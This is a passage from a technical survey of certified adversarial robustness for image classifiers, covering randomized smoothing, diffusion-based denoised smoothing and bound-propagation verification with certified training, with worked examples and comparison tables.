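*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the ball. The paper treats the choice of σ as a classification problem with a few possible values, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and applies randomized smoothing to that choice too. One vote picks σ and certifies that this choice stays the same within a radius R_σ. A second vote, using the chosen noise, picks the class and certifies it within a radius R_c. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and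 the error probabilities of the two votes are added.

The paper mainly compares dual smoothing with an earlier method that also adapts the noise. On ImageNet, dual smoothing certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, against 55.8% for the earlier method. But the paper's results for fixed noise are stronger at most radii. A classifier with σ = 0.5 throughout certified 64.4% at radius 0.5, 52.4% at 1.0 and 34.8% at 1.5, compared with 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% for dual smoothing. It certified nothing at radius 2.0, because 10,000 copies with this noise can certify a radius of at most 1.6. At that radius, dual smoothing certified 17.0% and fixed noise with σ = 1.0 certified 24.0%. The advantage of dual smoothing is that one system gives some protection at every radius, so the defender doesn't have to choose between small and large radii in advance.

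Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, vary the noise between pixels. Their method, UCAN, can add less noise at the center of a picture, where the object usually is, and more at the edges. If pixel value i receives noise with standard deviation σ_i, dividing each value by its σ_i turns the problem back into the ordinary one. The certified region is then an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with more noise. The largest ordinary ball inside it has radius

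min(σ_i) · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

so the pixel with the least noise determines the ℓ2 guarantee. With a noise pattern that was the same for every image, UCAN improved the certified ℓ2 radius only modestly, and on CIFAR-10 a hand-designed pattern made it worse.

UCAN's main results come from a version in which a small network generates both the noise levels and an offset from each image. The offset is a fixed picture μ(x) that is added to the input. On ImageNet, Hong and colleagues report certified accuracy of 62% at radius 0.5, 58% at 1.0 and 50% at 2.0. In the proof, they compute the noise settings from the clean image x and keep them fixed for every altered version of x. But a deployed system that receives an altered image x′ would compute the settings from x′. The proof doesn't show that these settings would be the same as those for x, a condition that Sun and colleagues do certify.

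As an extreme case, suppose the small network contains an ordinary, fragile classifier. When that classifier returns "panda", the offset turns the input into one standard picture of a panda, and every other class has its own standard picture. The base classifier then labels almost all noisy copies correctly, and the procedure certifies a large radius. But any adversarial example for the fragile classifier makes the system add the wrong class's offset, which changes the prediction. Hong and colleagues' generator is not built this way, although they observe that it produces large offsets. Their figures apply to a classifier with settings fixed using the clean image, which is not available during an attack.

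### Results on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at three ℓ2 radii. The first two rows use the best noise level for each radius, so their figures come from several classifiers. The two fixed-noise rows are results from Sun and colleagues, obtained with a denoiser.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% |
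| Salman and colleagues | 56% | 45% | 28% |
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Hong and colleagues, noise fixed from the clean image | 62% | 58% | 50% |

Excluding the last row, the best figure at radius 0.5 rose by about 15 percentage points between 2019 and 2025. At radius 2.0, the highest figure is still Salman and colleagues' 28% from 2019.

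Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, report 55.6% at radius 0.5 for HyCAS, which combines smoothing with layers that limit how much a change can grow. There is reason to doubt this figure, because they argue that a stack of blocks, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, also has a constant of at most 2. Lipschitz constants multiply, so the constant for ten blocks could reach 1,024.

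The Gaussian vote alone can't account for their results either. They report 5.42% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25. Certifying an image at that radius would take a unanimous vote of about 10^16 noisy copies. Their comparison also lists 0% certified accuracy for ordinary smoothing at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, where Cohen and colleagues certified 49%.

### Small changes to every pixel

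Gaussian smoothing gives a guarantee in ℓ2 distance, and it translates poorly to ℓ∞. If an attacker changes each of d values by at most ε, the ℓ2 length of the change can be as large as ε√d. For an ImageNet picture, with its 150,528 values, √d is about 388. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore covers an ℓ∞ limit of only 0.5/388, or 0.33/255. That is less than one brightness step, so for an ordinary 8-bit file, the ℓ∞ ball contains only the original image. (The same certificate does cover a change of one step to any 16,000 of the values.)

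Covering the common limit of 8/255 would require a radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white, and no classifier could recognize much in images that noisy.

This is why the certificates don't contradict the successful attacks of Gao and colleagues. On an ImageNet-sized picture, their limit of 8/255 allows changes whose length is more than six times the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 copies at σ = 0.5. A smoothed classifier can therefore be provably robust within a radius of 1.15 and still fail under every one of those attacks.

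Results are better on small images. Salman and colleagues certified 24% of the CIFAR-10 test images at radius 1.75, just enough to cover every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. For example, averaging each 4×4 block of a 224×224 image gives a 56×56 image with a quarter of the noise. If the defender adds four times as much noise to the large image, the certified radius also grows by a factor of four. But √d is four times as large too, so the ℓ∞ guarantee doesn't change.

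Changing the shape of the noise does not solve the problem. Hong and colleagues list a distribution designed for ℓ∞, with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), whose certified ℓ∞ radius is λ · log(1/(2(1 − p_A))). This noise has a standard deviation of roughly λd/√3 per pixel, where d is the number of pixels. To keep the picture recognizable, λ must therefore shrink as 1/d, and the radius shrinks with it, which is worse than 1/√d. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that the same kind of decline occurs for a broad class of noise distributions.

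### Voting over rotations

Smoothing can also certify changes that alter many pixels by a large amount but can be described by a few numbers. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) notes earlier work that does this for rotation and translation. For rotation, the system turns the image by many random angles and takes a vote. An attacker who rotates the image shifts the distribution of angles, so the same calculation along a line applies, with degrees in place of pixel values. With a standard deviation of 10° and p_A = 0.989, the certified range would be 23° either way. This range doesn't depend on the size of the image, because the angle is a single number. Rotating a grid of pixels requires interpolation, however, so two rotations in a row do not give exactly the same picture as one, and the certificate has to bound the difference.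 The certificate also covers only rotations, not other changes to the pixels. Gao and colleagues attacked a defense that rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90°. With 50 gradient steps and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, their attack succeeded on all of the images.

### Certificates on wrong predictions

An attacker who ignores the limit can craft an image that gets the wrong label and a large certified radius, as Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking Certified Defenses*. Their attack changes the image by far more than the certified radius, but the changes are smooth, like a soft shadow or a tint, so people hardly notice them. It searches for an image that the classifier confidently assigns to the wrong class even under noise, so the certification procedure returns a large radius for that class.

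This is consistent with the theorem, because the unaltered image lies outside the ball around the altered one, and g gives the same wrong answer throughout that ball. But it means that a large certified radius can't be taken as a sign that nobody has tampered with the input.

### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for cases where rounding makes a certified radius slightly too large, and found adversarial examples within the certified radius for linear classifiers and neural networks. They propose using *interval arithmetic*, in which the computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for every intermediate result, so it can report a radius that remains valid despite rounding.

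*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) describes a rounding problem specific to smoothing. The computer rounds each sum of input x and noise z, and the last digits of the result can reveal which x it started from. The noisy copies of two inputs may then share few actual values, even if their distributions overlap heavily in theory. The proof relies on this overlap, so it can fail for a base classifier that reacts to those digits. Voráček and Hein constructed one for which the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lay at distance 0.8. They also produced false certificates on CIFAR-10.

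Their classifiers were built to exploit the flaw, and nobody has shown that ordinary trained networks do so. Still, the theorem's main appeal is that it holds for every f, and with ordinary floating-point noise it doesn't. Voráček and Hein also give a repair for images with a fixed set of pixel values. It samples the noisy values exactly on a discrete grid, using only fair coin flips for randomness. On the standard classifiers they tested, its certificates matched those from floating-point noise, and it ran at essentially the same speed.

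### The price in computation and accuracy

Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card of the time, and a CIFAR-10 picture took 15 seconds. Dual smoothing requires about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. A defender can certify a test set once and then make predictions with 100 copies, but each prediction still takes 100 times as much computation as on an undefended network.

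*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* claims to certify nearly ten times faster by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. A radius obtained this way is proven only if the calculation also accounts for the approximation's error. This condition is especially important because the reported gains are so large. At an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 on CIFAR-10, the paper reports 81.0% certified accuracy for its method and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison.

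The loss of accuracy is harder to reduce. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet pictures correctly. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, the smoothed version classified 67% correctly with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.0, all without any attack. Their certified radius is already the largest that can be proved from the vote shares, so without extra information about the network, larger certificates at the same σ require a base classifier that recognizes more of the noisy copies.

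## Placing a denoiser inside randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier to recognize noisy images. *Denoised smoothing* instead leaves the classifier as it is and removes the noise from each noisy copy of the image before classifying it. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) designed this method for classifiers that the defender can't or doesn't want to retrain, such as the image-recognition services that Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell online.

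### Why the certificate holds for any denoiser

The system adds Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ to the image, passes the result through a denoiser D, and classifies the output with a pretrained network f. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(D(x + z)) = c) is largest.

The denoiser D and the network f together form a base classifier, h(y) = f(D(y)), so Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives the usual radius, with p_A the share of noisy copies that h assigns to the top class. The proof uses only the noise added at the start, so it holds for any D. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property of smoothing, since the certificate depends only on the class probabilities under noise.

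A bad denoiser therefore lowers accuracy but can't make a certificate false. If D turns every image into a grey blur, h gives mostly wrong answers or none that wins the vote, and few images earn a correct certificate. Kassis and colleagues objected to purification because the denoising network has exploitable errors. D has them too, but the theorem covers even the worst base classifier with the measured vote share, so an attacker who knows every weakness of D still can't change the winner of the vote from inside the certified ball.

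The denoiser used by Salman and colleagues only has to remove Gaussian noise of a known strength. They state that it is not intended to remove the attacker's changes, which may be very hard to find. Removing the noise is much easier because the defender chooses it and can produce unlimited training examples.

In their experiments, smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 without a denoiser certified 4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33%, compared with 52% for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. They got the best CIFAR-10 results by training the denoiser to preserve the class that the classifier f assigns to the clean image, instead of only making the pixels match. This requires gradients through f, which the customer of an online service doesn't have. Training the denoiser with other networks in place of f still gave 31% on ImageNet.

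### One step of a diffusion model

A better denoiser could narrow the gap between 33% and 52%. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a published diffusion model and a published classifier, and retrained neither for their main results.

The two kinds of noise first have to match. Smoothing produces x + σz, while a diffusion model expects an image of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where α depends on the timestep. Multiplying the smoothed image by √α gives

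√α · x + √α · σz,

which has the right form if √α · σ = √(1 − α). Squaring and rearranging gives

σ² = (1 − α)/α, or α = 1/(1 + σ²).

If σ = 0.5 for pixel values from 0 to 1, it becomes 1 on the diffusion model's scale of −1 to 1, which is twice as wide, and the formula gives α = 1/2. The system multiplies the noisy image by √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 and looks up the timestep at which α is closest to 1/2. The network predicts the noise, and subtracting this prediction from the noisy image gives an estimate of the clean one. A radius calculated on the wider scale must be halved before it is compared with those in other papers.

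Mistakes in this matching are fairly harmless. For example, someone who forgot to double σ would get α = 0.8, and the network would be set for less noise than the image contains. The vote would probably become less decisive, but the certificate would still be valid as long as the radius formula used the noise actually added.

Carlini and colleagues denoise in a single step, using the network's first estimate of the clean image, whereas DiffPure takes many small steps. The single-step result is blurry but mostly faithful. The full process gives sharper images, but it adds details that can turn the object into something else, and ordinary classifiers recognized its outputs less often.

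They also investigated why a diffusion model works better than a denoiser built for one noise level. They trained several models on CIFAR-10 and measured a classifier's accuracy on images denoised at σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the usual full range. Training on other noise levels evidently helps, even though the defense uses only one.

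### Certified accuracy by radius

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues passed the denoised images to BEiT, a large classifier that labels 88.6% of clean images correctly. They ran the certification on 1,000 test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for each noise level. Its last row gives the best result at each radius among the networks in their comparison that were trained specially for smoothing.

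| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Best earlier result | – | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |

The zeros follow from the number of copies. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 can certify a radius of only about 3.2σ.

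The improvement at radius 0.5 is 14 percentage points, and later work has not always matched it. Sun and colleagues' fixed-noise classifier, which also had a denoiser, reached 64.4% in 2025. The advantage disappears at larger radii. The paper's comparison lists slightly higher figures for earlier defenses at 1.5 and 2.0, although the paper claims better results than any earlier certified defense up to radius 2. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under very heavy noise the denoiser adds content that was not in the original image, and so sometimes gives the classifier a clear picture of the wrong thing.

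On CIFAR-10, the same approach reached a certified accuracy of 76.7% at radius 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5, 45.3% at 0.75 and 32.1% at 1.0. The best earlier results were higher at the two largest radii, at 52.4% and 39.8%.

The classifiers were trained on much larger image collections than the ones they were tested on, which might explain some of the gain, but a CIFAR-10 experiment makes it unlikely to explain all of it. A smaller network trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. After further training on denoised images, it reached 63.8%, slightly more than the large classifier without such training. Denoised images differ slightly from clean ones, and a classifier can learn to adjust to the difference. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the same mismatch.

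### DensePure: a vote inside the vote

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) returns to multi-step denoising but repeats it. It runs the denoiser 40 times on each noisy copy, with different random draws and 10 steps per run, and classifies all 40 results. The most common class counts as one vote in the outer, certified vote. The theorem allows a random base classifier, so this inner vote can also be part of h.

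The inner vote makes h's labels more consistent across noisy copies. Suppose there are two classes and each denoising run gives "panda" with probability 0.6 on every noisy copy. If h labels each copy from one run, p_A is 0.6 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.13. If h uses the majority of 40 runs, "panda" gets more than 20 of them about 87% of the time, and the radius grows to 0.56. For images on which the runs are usually wrong, the inner vote makes the correct label less likely.

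Xiao and colleagues also give a theory of why denoising helps. If the reverse process is exact, starting it from an attacked image x_a produces a clean image x with probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_a‖² / (2σ²)),

where p(x) is the density of natural images. The process thus favors images that are both common and close to the input. They show that choosing the most probable x gives the right class throughout a union of convex regions, which could be much larger than a ball. But calculating those regions would require knowing p(x), and real diffusion models only approximate the reverse process. The radii they report come from randomized smoothing.

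The ImageNet results below all use the same diffusion model and classifier.

| Certified accuracy (%) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, Carlini and colleagues' figures | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| One step, repeated by Xiao and colleagues | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| DensePure | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, and DensePure beats it by about 7 points on average. The one-step method scored up to 9 points higher in Xiao and colleagues' tests than in the original ones, so differences of a few points between papers mean little. On CIFAR-10, however, it scored lower in their tests than in the original ones. DensePure's 76.6% at radius 0.25 and 64.6% at radius 0.5 are clearly better than those lower scores, but are close to the original 76.7% and 63.0%.

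The experiments also support the explanation about invented details. Using more denoising steps reduced certified accuracy without the inner vote but improved it with the vote. Carlini and colleagues had earlier avoided the problem with a sampler that takes many steps but adds no fresh noise. At σ = 1.0, it raised the smaller CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but required 35 passes through the diffusion model instead of one.

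### Successors from 2024 to 2026

Most later work focuses on reducing the denoiser's computation. *Consistency Purification* (2024) uses a consistency model, which is trained to map a noisy image to a clean one in a single pass. In these models the timestep equals the standard deviation of the noise, so the matching formula reduces to t = σ.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, merge the denoiser and classifier into one network that classifies the noisy image directly. They report higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than diffusion-based methods, by 5.3% on average and up to 11.6% at larger radii, with 85 times less computation. The merged network needs its own training, which denoised smoothing mainly serves to avoid. If these results hold, the extra training is worthwhile for anyone who has to certify many images.

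*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) claims even higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 84.5% at radius 0.25 and 78.2% at 0.5, and a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion pipelines. The comparison is fair only if the newer certificate, like a smoothing certificate, holds however closely the network's internal features follow a Gaussian mixture.

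### The same parts as DiffPure

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes DiffPure and the method of Carlini and colleagues as a single framework that two groups introduced at the same time. The two systems have much the same parts but use them differently.

| | DiffPure | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | Gaussian, then a rescaling | Gaussian, then a rescaling |
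| How the designer sets its level | By accuracy under attack | By σ, which also enters the radius formula |
| Denoising | Many steps, with fresh noise | One step, without fresh noise |
| Answer | Class of one purified image | Most common class over many copies, or no answer |
| Calculation for each image | None | Lower bound on the vote share, then a radius |
| Evidence | Attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 failed | Proof for an ℓ2 ball |

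DiffPure's first step adds the same noise as randomized smoothing, written in different notation. With α = 0.9, the value in the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the matching formula gives σ = 1/3 on the wide scale, or about 0.17 for pixel values from 0 to 1. The later steps could count as part of the base classifier, so one could certify DiffPure by voting over many purifications and bounding the vote share. At that noise level, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only 0.64. The attacks on DiffPure could change an image by up to 1.74, so the certificate would leave most of the ball they search uncovered.

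The proof needs three things: Gaussian noise on the input, a vote, and a lower bound on the vote share.

The overlap calculation no longer applies if the attacked image also reaches the system without noise. In TARO, for example, the algorithm that Wesego and Rooshenas give starts from the received image and adds noise only to the copies it sends to the denoiser. Using the input several times is a problem even if noise is added each time, because several noisy copies together reveal more than one. Four independent copies with noise σ reveal an attacker's shift as clearly as one copy with noise σ/2. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the input repeatedly to guide the denoising, but keeps a certificate by using differential privacy to track how much these uses reveal in total.

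Without the vote, the guarantee is much weaker. In the earlier example, "panda" received 98.9% of the votes, which gave a certified radius of 1.15 at σ = 0.5. If an attacker makes a change of length 1.0, the theorem guarantees only that "panda" keeps 61% of the copies. That is enough to win the vote every time, given enough copies. But a system that classifies a single copy could be wrong 39% of the time, and an attacker who submits the image ten times could have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

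Without the lower bound, the vote may be just as robust, but nobody knows the radius for a given image. A small vote certifies little even with the bound. If ten out of ten copies agree, the 99.9% lower bound on their share is 0.501, which gives a radius of practically zero. In one test, Kassis and colleagues had DiffPure vote over 128 copies. If unanimous, that vote would still certify a radius of only 0.27 at DiffPure's noise level.

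### The number of forward passes

Nguyen and colleagues report that DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps and 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 GPU. The compute comparison below uses their step count and 10,000 noisy copies per certificate.

| System | Passes through the diffusion model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, one purification | 100 | Prediction |
| One-step denoising, 100 copies | 100 | Prediction by vote |
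| One-step denoising, 10,000 copies | 10,000 | Certificate |
| DiffPure, 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 | Certificate |
| DensePure, 10,000 copies | 4,000,000 | Certificate |

A vote over 100 one-step copies needs no more passes through the diffusion model than a single run of DiffPure, although it runs the classifier 100 times instead of once. Certification takes much more computation, and certifying DiffPure would take over 11 hours per picture on that card. DensePure with 10 runs of 2 steps would need 200,000 passes, and Xiao and colleagues say this less demanding setting still gives useful certificates.

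For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 copies per second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. For ImageNet, they report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. At that rate, 10,000 copies take about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds covers a whole batch, or more than four hours if it covers a single copy.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a rival method with deterministic certificates, considers this much computation prohibitive. It also argues that an error rate of 0.1% is too high for critical security uses, and that reducing it would need many more copies. But when the vote is unanimous, doubling the number of copies cuts the permitted error rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% while keeping the same radius.

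### An attack that left one-step denoising with 0%

Wesego and Rooshenas tested one-step denoising on CIFAR-10 against DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, and its accuracy fell to 0%. This does not by itself contradict the method's certified accuracy of 76.7% at radius 0.25, because an attack contradicts a certificate only if it stays within the radius certified for that image and changes the result of the full vote.

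The attack does not limit the ℓ2 length of its changes, and Wesego and Rooshenas don't report the length of the changes behind the 0%, so their result doesn't show that any of them stayed within a certified radius. Smooth changes can easily exceed one. A faint tint that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 5 of the 255 brightness steps has an ℓ2 length of 1.09, while the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at σ = 0.25 is 0.95.

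They also don't describe the system under attack as a certified vote. The test used 20 random draws, and even if all 20 had counted as votes and agreed, they would have certified a radius of at most 0.14 at that noise level. The 0% is therefore weak evidence about the certificate, but it does suggest that one-step denoising doesn't stop changes outside the certified ball. Measuring the ℓ2 length of each successful change and running the full vote on it would show whether the attack results conflict with the certificate. If many changes lay inside their certified radii and still altered the vote, the likely cause would be a fault in the code, because the permitted error rate of 0.1% is too low to explain them.

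## Computing bounds through the network layer by layer

Randomized smoothing needs thousands of passes through a network because its proof uses only how often the network returns each class. *Bound propagation* uses the network's weights instead. It starts from each pixel's range of values in the perturbation ball and computes a range for every value in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the class scores. A positive lower bound on the margin is a deterministic certificate. Most work on bound propagation deals with ℓ∞ limits, for which Gaussian smoothing gives weak guarantees.

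### Intervals

Many image classifiers alternate two kinds of layer. A linear layer computes Wx + b from its input x, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. A convolution is a special case of a linear layer. A ReLU layer replaces negative values with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

*Interval bound propagation* keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every value. For a linear layer, Melis and colleagues write the rule in terms of the midpoints μ = (l + u)/2 and the half-widths r = (u − l)/2:

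μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0).

Consider a tiny network with two inputs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 + 0.5)
margin = h1 + h2 − 0.3

At x = (0.6, 0.4), h1 is 0.2, h2 is 0.3 and the margin is 0.2. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. Before the ReLUs, the intervals have midpoints 0.2 and 0.3, and both have half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. So h1 lies between 0 and 0.4, and h2 between 0.1 and 0.5. The lower bound on the margin is 0 + 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the method can't certify the prediction.

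But the prediction can't change. Neither ReLU receives a negative input anywhere in this ball, so h1 + h2 = (x1 − x2) + (x2 − x1 + 0.5) = 0.5, and the margin is exactly 0.2 throughout. The interval bound is too low because it combines the smallest h1 with the smallest h2. The first requires x1 − x2 = 0 and the second requires x1 − x2 = 0.4, so no input gives both. The margin is at least 0.2 for every input, inside the ball or outside it, since ReLU(z) is never less than z. A failed certificate therefore doesn't show that an input is vulnerable.

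For radii ε up to 0.1, the interval bound is 0.2 − 4ε, so the method certifies only radii below 0.05. At radius 0.04, for example, the bound is 0.04.

A verification method is *sound* if every certificate it issues is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete.

### Linear bounds

Intervals lose the information that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. Wong and Kolter's method and CROWN, both from 2018, keep this information by bounding each value with linear functions of the input.

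A ReLU whose input z can't be negative returns z, and one whose input can't be positive returns 0. Both are linear already. If z can have either sign, the ReLU is *unstable*, and its output lies between two lines:

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where a can be any number from 0 to 1.

CROWN works backwards from the margin. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last ReLU layer's outputs and replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the weight is positive, or its upper line if the weight is negative. Then it substitutes the formula for the layer before and repeats. What remains is a linear function of the pixels, w·x + c, that never exceeds the true margin in the ball. Its smallest value in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x is

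w·x + c − ε · (|w1| + |w2| + …).

In the example at radius 0.1, both ReLUs are stable. The inputs cancel, w is zero, and the bound is exactly 0.2.

At radius 0.15, x1 − x2 ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, so the first ReLU is unstable. Its lower line, with slope a, gives a margin of at least 0.2 − (1 − a)(x1 − x2), which is smallest at x1 − x2 = 0.5. Wong and Kolter set a to the slope of the upper line, here 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. CROWN sets a to 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and to 0 otherwise.

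| Radius | True smallest margin | Intervals | Wong and Kolter | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.117 | 0.2 |

A slope of 0 would have given a bound of −0.3 at radius 0.15, no better than intervals. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so any certificate is correct even if a poor search leaves the bound loose.

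CROWN's bound is exact here only because the example is small. In a deep network with thousands of unstable ReLUs, the gaps between the upper and lower lines add up, so linear bounds also fail to certify many robust inputs.

### Splitting the problem into cases

*Branch and bound* makes such a method complete. It picks an unstable ReLU and treats z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, and the method computes a new bound for each. A positive bound settles the case. Otherwise, the method splits the case again on another ReLU. If it finds an input with a negative margin, that input is an adversarial example and the method stops. Once it has split every unstable ReLU, no approximation is left. With k unstable ReLUs there can be 2^k cases, so the method is practical only if the bounds settle most of them early.

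The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this splitting with linear bounds. The β part handles the condition that defines each case. In the example at radius 0.15, when x1 − x2 ≤ 0, h1 is 0 and the margin is 0.2 − (x1 − x2). Minimizing this over the whole ball ignores the condition and gives −0.3. When the condition holds, adding β(x1 − x2) with β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression, so minimizing the new expression over the ball still gives a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the inputs cancel and the bound is 0.2. In the other case, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the margin is exactly 0.2, which completes the proof.

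Splitting alone is rarely enough to certify a network whose bounds are very loose. Researchers more often train the network to have tight bounds from the start.

### Training a network on its own bounds

In a layer with 1,000 inputs and weights of average size 0.03, some positive and some negative, input intervals of half-width r produce output intervals of half-width 1,000 × 0.03 × r = 30r. A ReLU halves an interval centered on zero, so the layer and ReLU together multiply the half-width by 15. After four such layers, a change of 2/255 per input value grows to a half-width of about 400, which is too wide to separate one class from another.

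Training on adversarial examples doesn't solve this. Melis and colleagues trained a seven-layer network this way on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. It classified 88.67% of clean images correctly and 72.41% under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. They put its certified accuracy at about zero. Ten images alone are too few to establish that figure, but the same happened with their four other adversarially trained networks.

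Singla and Feizi describe a similar problem with certificates that bound a network's curvature, meaning how fast its gradient can change. In deep networks trained without regard to the bound, the bound can be so large that the certificate is useless. They solve this by adding the bound to the training loss.

*Certified training* applies this idea to the margin. Ordinary training lowers the network's error on each image. Certified training instead computes a lower bound on the margin against every other class and lowers the error the network would have if those bounds were its actual margins. This error is an upper limit on the worst error in the ball. Lowering it steers the network toward narrow intervals. In the example above, a network that used the constant 0.5 in place of h1 + h2 would have the same margin in the ball, but its interval bound would be 0.2 instead of −0.2.

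The intervals are so wide at first that training needs to raise ε gradually. The original method did this over hundreds of passes through the data, according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Later work shortened this process with better starting weights and a penalty that limits the width of the intervals.

Plain intervals give the loosest bounds but train the best networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to intervals changing more smoothly as the weights change. Melis and colleagues cite work that found the same for other linear bounds, which make the training objective discontinuous and hard to optimize.

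Training on intervals alone rules out any network whose accuracy depends on large contributions that cancel each other out, even if that network is robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it gives 67.49% accuracy on clean images, 21 percentage points below the network that Melis and colleagues trained on adversarial examples.

Newer methods reduce this cost by mixing two kinds of error. MTL-IBP minimizes

(1 − λ) · (error on an adversarial example) + λ · (error computed from the interval bounds).

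The first part is at most the worst error in the ball and the second is at least that error, so λ moves the objective between an underestimate and an overestimate. SABR, another method, computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example. Neither objective is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst error, but this doesn't affect the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the trained network over the whole ball.

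AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues, June 2026) changes the first part of the MTL-IBP objective. A *teacher*, a network trained on adversarial examples, assigns probabilities to the classes for the clean image. The new network, the *student*, learns to give the same probabilities for the attacked image. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target, whereas ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the objective smoother. The interval bounds and the final verification do not use the teacher.

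On TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, lowering λ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raised accuracy on clean images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once the bounds became too loose.

### AD-CERT and its predecessors

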